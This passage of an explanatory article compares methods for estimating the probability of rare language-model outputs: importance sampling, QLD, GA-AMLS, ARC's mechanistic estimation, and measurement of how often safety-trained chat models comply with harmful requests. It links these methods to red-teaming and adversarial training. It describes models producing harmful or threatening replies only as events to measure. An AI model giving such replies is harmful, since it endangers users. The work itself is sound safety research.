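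Wu and Hilton explain this by saying that a linear function approximates a larger model less well, and that larger models are more likely to have behaviours that depend on interactions between tokens. The icl inputs fit this explanation. Each one pairs the letters of "ARCTHEORY" with random words that start with them, then ends with a random letter and "for". If the last letter is one it has already seen, a model that has learned to copy from its context can repeat the earlier word, so its output depends on two tokens jointly, much as in the matching pairs. If the four-layer model copies in this way and the one-layer model doesn't, which Wu and Hilton didn't test, that would explain why ITGIS went from 0.80 to 2.30 while MHIS went from 1.23 to 0.55.

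Depth explains much less about the other inputs. ITGIS won on spanish and camel at every size, and MHIS won on hex and colon at every size. On english, MHIS won only on the one-layer model, the opposite of the depth pattern. Hilton, asked about the spread between distributions, could say only that some are probably much harder than others. The averages are also quite noisy, since there are only eight distributions. The gap is 0.44 at four layers, with a standard error of about 0.28, and 0.18 at one layer, with a standard error of about 0.23.

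### Which one to run

The input distribution may determine which method to use. ITGIS is defined only when tokens are independent. According to the Alignment Research Center, MHIS doesn't need independence, though it makes proposals easy to draw. The walk uses p only through the ratio p(x′)/p(x), so MHIS could in principle work with a distribution defined by another language model, given a suitable proposal.

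If tokens are independent, MHIS is the better first choice for a model with several layers, and ITGIS for a one-layer model. This rule was wrong about spanish, camel and english on the four-layer model, so it is only a starting point, and what you know about the behaviour should count for more. If the output seems to depend on a match, a copy or a particular combination of tokens, ITGIS is likely to miss it however many layers the model has. If a few tokens each make the output more likely on their own, ITGIS should do well, and it doesn't rely on a random walk, which could fail to mix.

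Trying both on your own problem is better still. Tuning the temperature already involves running each method on easier tokens whose probabilities naive sampling can measure, so you can compare their best scores there without extra runs. The comparison isn't conclusive, since a method that works at a probability of 10^-4 may find nothing at 10^-8.

The tuned temperature of MHIS may also help in choosing between the two methods. In the settings that Wu lists, it was 2.24 or higher for nine of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, and ITGIS did better on all nine. It was 1.00 or lower for ten, and MHIS did better on nine of those. A high best temperature suggests that MHIS gained little by following the target logit closely, possibly because the walk got stuck at lower temperatures. This pattern was noticed after the fact on three small models, and the cut-offs wouldn't carry over to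 a model with differently scaled logits.

When the stakes justify running both methods on the rare targets themselves, the hits are worth examining as well as the estimates. If ITGIS estimates 10^-12 from hits that all contain the same few tokens, and MHIS estimates 10^-9 from hits with many different tokens in the same relation to one another, ITGIS has probably found only a small part of what MHIS found, and the larger estimate is more credible. If MHIS gives the higher estimate but nearly all its samples are hits, the first thing to check is its estimate of Z, by rerunning MHIS at a higher temperature.

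## How far the estimates can be trusted

Both importance sampling methods return zero if they never draw an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton also tested an approach they call activation extrapolation, which needs no such input. It runs the model on ordinary inputs from p, fits a distribution to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) or its logits, and estimates the rare event's probability from the tail of that distribution.

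Their stronger version is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). The last thing the test models compute before the logits is a vector of 512 numbers, and a single matrix multiplication turns this vector into logits. QLD works on these vectors:

1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs from p and save the vector for each.
2. "Whiten" the vectors, which means rescaling them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally.
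3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output the target, and note its direction.
4. Split every saved vector into the part along that direction and the remainder.
5. Combine each of the n parts with each of the n remainders, and report the share of the n² combinations that would produce the target.

This gives 65,536² ≈ 4.3 billion artificial vectors, as many as the brute-force reference had real samples. For any given remainder, the parts that produce the target fill a single interval, so QLD can sort the parts once and quickly count those in the interval without checking every vector.

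The benefit of recombining the two pieces depends on how evenly they affect the output. Suppose the pieces are independent and normally distributed. If the target appears when their sum passes a high threshold, QLD needs about 10,000 samples to detect an event of probability 10^-8. If only one piece affects the output, recombining doesn't help, and QLD needs about 10^8 samples, like naive sampling.

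QLD also requires the pieces to be independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose the target needs both pieces to be unusually large, and each is large on one input in 10,000. QLD's estimate will be about 10^-8. The true probability could be as high as 10^-4 if the same inputs tend to make both pieces large, or far below 10^-8 if inputs that make one large keep the other small. Wu and Hilton found that using many more samples improved QLD only up to a plateau, where it still performed worse than importance sampling. They attribute this to the independence assumption.

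QLD's average losses in 2024 were 1.70, 2.09 and 2.16 on the one-, two- and four-layer models, worse than those of ITGIS and MHIS at every size. A simpler baseline, which fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest one, did only slightly better than guessing a constant.

### The same benchmark without the fit

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu reused the benchmark and got a different ranking. They left out Wu and Hilton's fitted curve because fitting it requires the true probabilities, which a user doesn't have. So the 2024 losses measure how informative the estimates are after a correction fitted to the true probabilities, while the 2026 losses measure the error in the uncorrected estimates a user would get.

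To score zeros without the fit, Parulekar and Liu designed a loss with a small constant, ε, that keeps it finite, and a setting for how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. In the near-symmetric form, ignoring ε, an estimate that is m times too high or m times too low scores

2(√m + 1/√m − 2).

An estimate that is off by a factor of 10 scores about 3, one off by a factor of 100 about 16, and one off by a factor of 1,000 about 59.

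| Method | 2024 loss: 1 / 2 / 4 layers | 2026 near-symmetric loss: 1 / 2 / 4 layers | Seconds per estimate, 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 1.37 / 1.70 / 1.92 | 225 / 443 / 707 | 72 |
| MHIS | 1.55 / 1.65 / 1.48 | 456 / 453 / 380 | 132 |
| QLD | 1.70 / 2.09 / 2.16 | 67 / 54 / 47 | 1.33 |
| GA-AMLS | not tested | 17 / 51 / 28 | 408 |

GA-AMLS (Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting) is Parulekar and Liu's own method. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors, keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target, copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again, and moves each one by a random walk. It repeats this until the survivors produce the target, then multiplies the survival rates to estimate the target's probability. Twenty rounds at 40% give an estimate of about 10^-8.

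ITGIS and MHIS compared much as before, with the same method winning in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. ITGIS still did better on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model. They nearly tied on the two-layer model, though ITGIS was now slightly ahead. But both did far worse than QLD, and Parulekar and Liu attribute this largely to zero estimates. Of the two, only ITGIS ever beat QLD, on the one- and two-layer models with the icl prompt.

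How far the importance sampling methods fell behind depends on ε. At the value Parulekar and Liu used, 3.5 × 10^-12, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 if the true probability is 10^-9 and about 3,400 if it is 10^-5. A method that always estimated zero would average a loss of roughly 600 to 700 on this benchmark, so ITGIS's 707 on the four-layer model is about as bad. Making ε a hundred times larger would cut the loss for a zero estimate at 10^-5 to about a tenth. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, GA-AMLS stayed ahead on the one- and four-layer models. The importance sampling losses fell steeply as ε grew, and at the largest values their position relative to the other methods changed.

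Some of QLD's gain comes from a bug fix. The search for the shortest vector had rejected some acceptable vectors near the boundary, and Parulekar and Liu report that correcting this improved QLD's results. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in the same routine but didn't expect them to have affected anything. ITGIS and MHIS ran at the temperatures Wu and Hilton had chosen under the old scoring. Other temperatures would probably do better under the new loss, because the old scoring penalized estimates of zero only lightly, but this is an inference and the size of the improvement is unknown.

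Noise in the reference probabilities adds little to the loss, less than 0.1 even at 10^-9, where the error is 48%. It can still affect comparisons between methods with similar losses. After Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest reference hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently on the near-symmetric loss.

The new ranking of QLD above ITGIS is believable for raw estimates on this benchmark, but QLD is still inaccurate. A loss of 47 is equivalent to being wrong by a factor of about 650 on every token. QLD is also worst on the rarest targets. On the four-layer model, its loss was about 10 for probabilities above roughly 5 × 10^-7, and 95 for those between about 1 × 10^-9 and 5 × 10^-9.

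QLD's answer can't safely be treated as an upper limit, even though most of its errors are overestimates. Parulekar and Liu find that QLD has the best average when the loss weighs underestimates heavily. But on the two-layer model with hexadecimal strings, its average under that loss was about 14,600. Even a millionfold overestimate gives a loss of only about 13, so at least one estimate must have been more than 10,000 times too low.

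Repeating the run wouldn't reveal such an error. Parulekar and Liu ran QLD and GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 targets, and differences between runs made up at most 1.2% of the variation in error. GA-AMLS also explores a distribution fitted to activations, so some of the vectors it finds may not correspond to any real text. In a small test on hexadecimal inputs with 12 targets, 8% of estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with the default distribution, compared with 92% with a normal distribution.

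QLD is still worth running alongside ITGIS because it is fast. It takes 1.33 seconds per target, plus 65,536 runs to collect activations that all targets share. For 256 targets on the two-layer model, QLD would take under six minutes plus the shared runs, while ITGIS would take about five hours. If ITGIS returns zero and QLD returns 10^-7, that is a reason to try other seeds and temperatures before believing the zero.

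### Probabilities without examples

Importance sampling is limited mainly by the need to find inputs that produce the target, and better tuning can't remove that limit. If a developer trains the model to lower the estimate, the training can only act on the inputs the method has found. As Wu and Hilton point out, this is essentially adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train on them. Conversely, any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if you can compute its importance weights.

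Wu and Hilton give an example in which the probability of an output is easy to estimate even though nobody can find an input that produces it. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits, called a hash. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, finding an input that gives one particular hash is computationally infeasible, so ITGIS and MHIS would estimate that hash's probability as zero. But the function's outputs look random, so on a wide range of inputs the probability should be about 2^-256, or 10^-77.

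Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation after other methods outperformed it in 2024, because QLD, an activation extrapolation method, can give a positive estimate without a single triggering input. Training a model to lower such an estimate might therefore remove failures that no search would find. They describe QLD as an early proof of concept.

David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, says in a series of posts on ARC's agenda that the paper "ultimately presents a negative result for our methods", because the method based on ARC's ideas lost to importance sampling. The 2026 re-test weakens that argument, since QLD now comes out ahead on raw estimates, but with errors of several hundredfold, the result is only weak support for ARC's methods.

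Matolcsi's larger objection, which doesn't depend on the ranking, is that he doesn't see how anyone could add up the probabilities of the many unlikely routes to a rare output. His example is giving ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and estimating how likely it is to write at least a hundred words that end in "I want to kill you". He reports that ARC usually answers that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows", but he says he still can't explain what that means. He is more hopeful about training a model to lower a much simpler estimate, though that estimate would still have to be reliable enough that training didn't just exploit its errors.

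### What ARC has done since

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its research around the more concrete goal of beating random sampling at estimating what a neural network does. The underlying conjecture, which ARC calls the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has an explanation of its structure that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The explanation can be no longer than the network's list of parameters, up to a constant factor, but it needn't make sense to a human. The algorithm must work "mechanistically", by deducing the answer from the network's structure. ARC expects a method that never does worse than sampling to do much better on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

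ARC illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe detector that fires only when three conditions hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, you can estimate their probabilities separately with about three million samples in total and multiply them to get 10^-18. Sampling the detector's output directly would take about 10^18 samples.

The estimates depend on knowing that the conditions are independent. Matolcsi describes a model that misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, where each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the three frequencies gives a probability of 8 × 10^-12 that a prompt has all three properties. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones, and the model's weights may not contain that correlation. ARC accepts this limit and aims only to recover correlations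 that the model has learned. Matolcsi thinks that aim is reasonable but doubts this approach can predict how often a model will misbehave by accident.

The clearest result so far is in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network whose layers multiply by a matrix and then apply a fixed function to each number. ARC estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights without running them, by tracking an approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. However, it often took longer to run because ARC hadn't optimised the code.

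The method's advantage was larger for rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as N random samples, it sometimes came within 30% of the true value for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N. For N = 65,536, that would be a probability of about 1.5 × 10^-7.

These networks were untrained, though, and the method relies on that. It starts by assuming that activations are normally distributed and corrects for the simplest departures from this. Training can make more complicated departures important, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. ARC suspects that some kind of "advice", updated at every training step, could supply this information, but it expects this extension to be much harder and says the method has no practical use without it.

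### From single tokens to whole replies

The 2024 benchmark and the re-test covered only independent input tokens, a single output token and models with at most four layers. A harmful reply can run to hundreds of tokens and take many different forms. Two methods from 2026 estimate the probability of rare full replies, but they fix the prompt and sample replies from the model, whereas ITGIS draws the input at random.

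Multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token of its reply gives the exact probability of the whole reply, so the tokens don't need to be independent.

Angell and colleagues estimated how often five safety-trained chat models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, would comply with 313 harmful requests. They sampled from altered versions of the models that produce harmful replies more readily, and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10^-4. The brute-force sampling drew 10,000 replies per request, and the comparison left out requests where none of those replies was harmful, so there is little to check estimates far below 10^-4 against.

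Ordinary rewording of a prompt, with no attempt at a jailbreak, often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the estimate from 5 × 10^-12 to 1.5 × 10^-3.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories would continue a fixed opening with 100 tokens of very hard-to-read text. Their method uses random walks that repeatedly cut a continuation at some point and have the model rewrite the rest, favouring extreme results more and more strongly. It then corrects for that preference. It reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did with the same number of generated tokens, about 400 million. In the far tail, doubling the length of the random walks changed some estimates by nearly their own size, so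 Dorman and colleagues regard those estimates as probably right only to the order of magnitude.

A developer also needs to know how risk varies across prompts, because a low estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about the next. Angell and colleagues reworded 309 of their requests 25 times each and estimated the risk of every version. From a random 30% of these versions, they could predict the highest risk among the other 70% quite reliably. But both groups contained rewordings of the same requests, whereas users will send a deployed model requests that no test set included.
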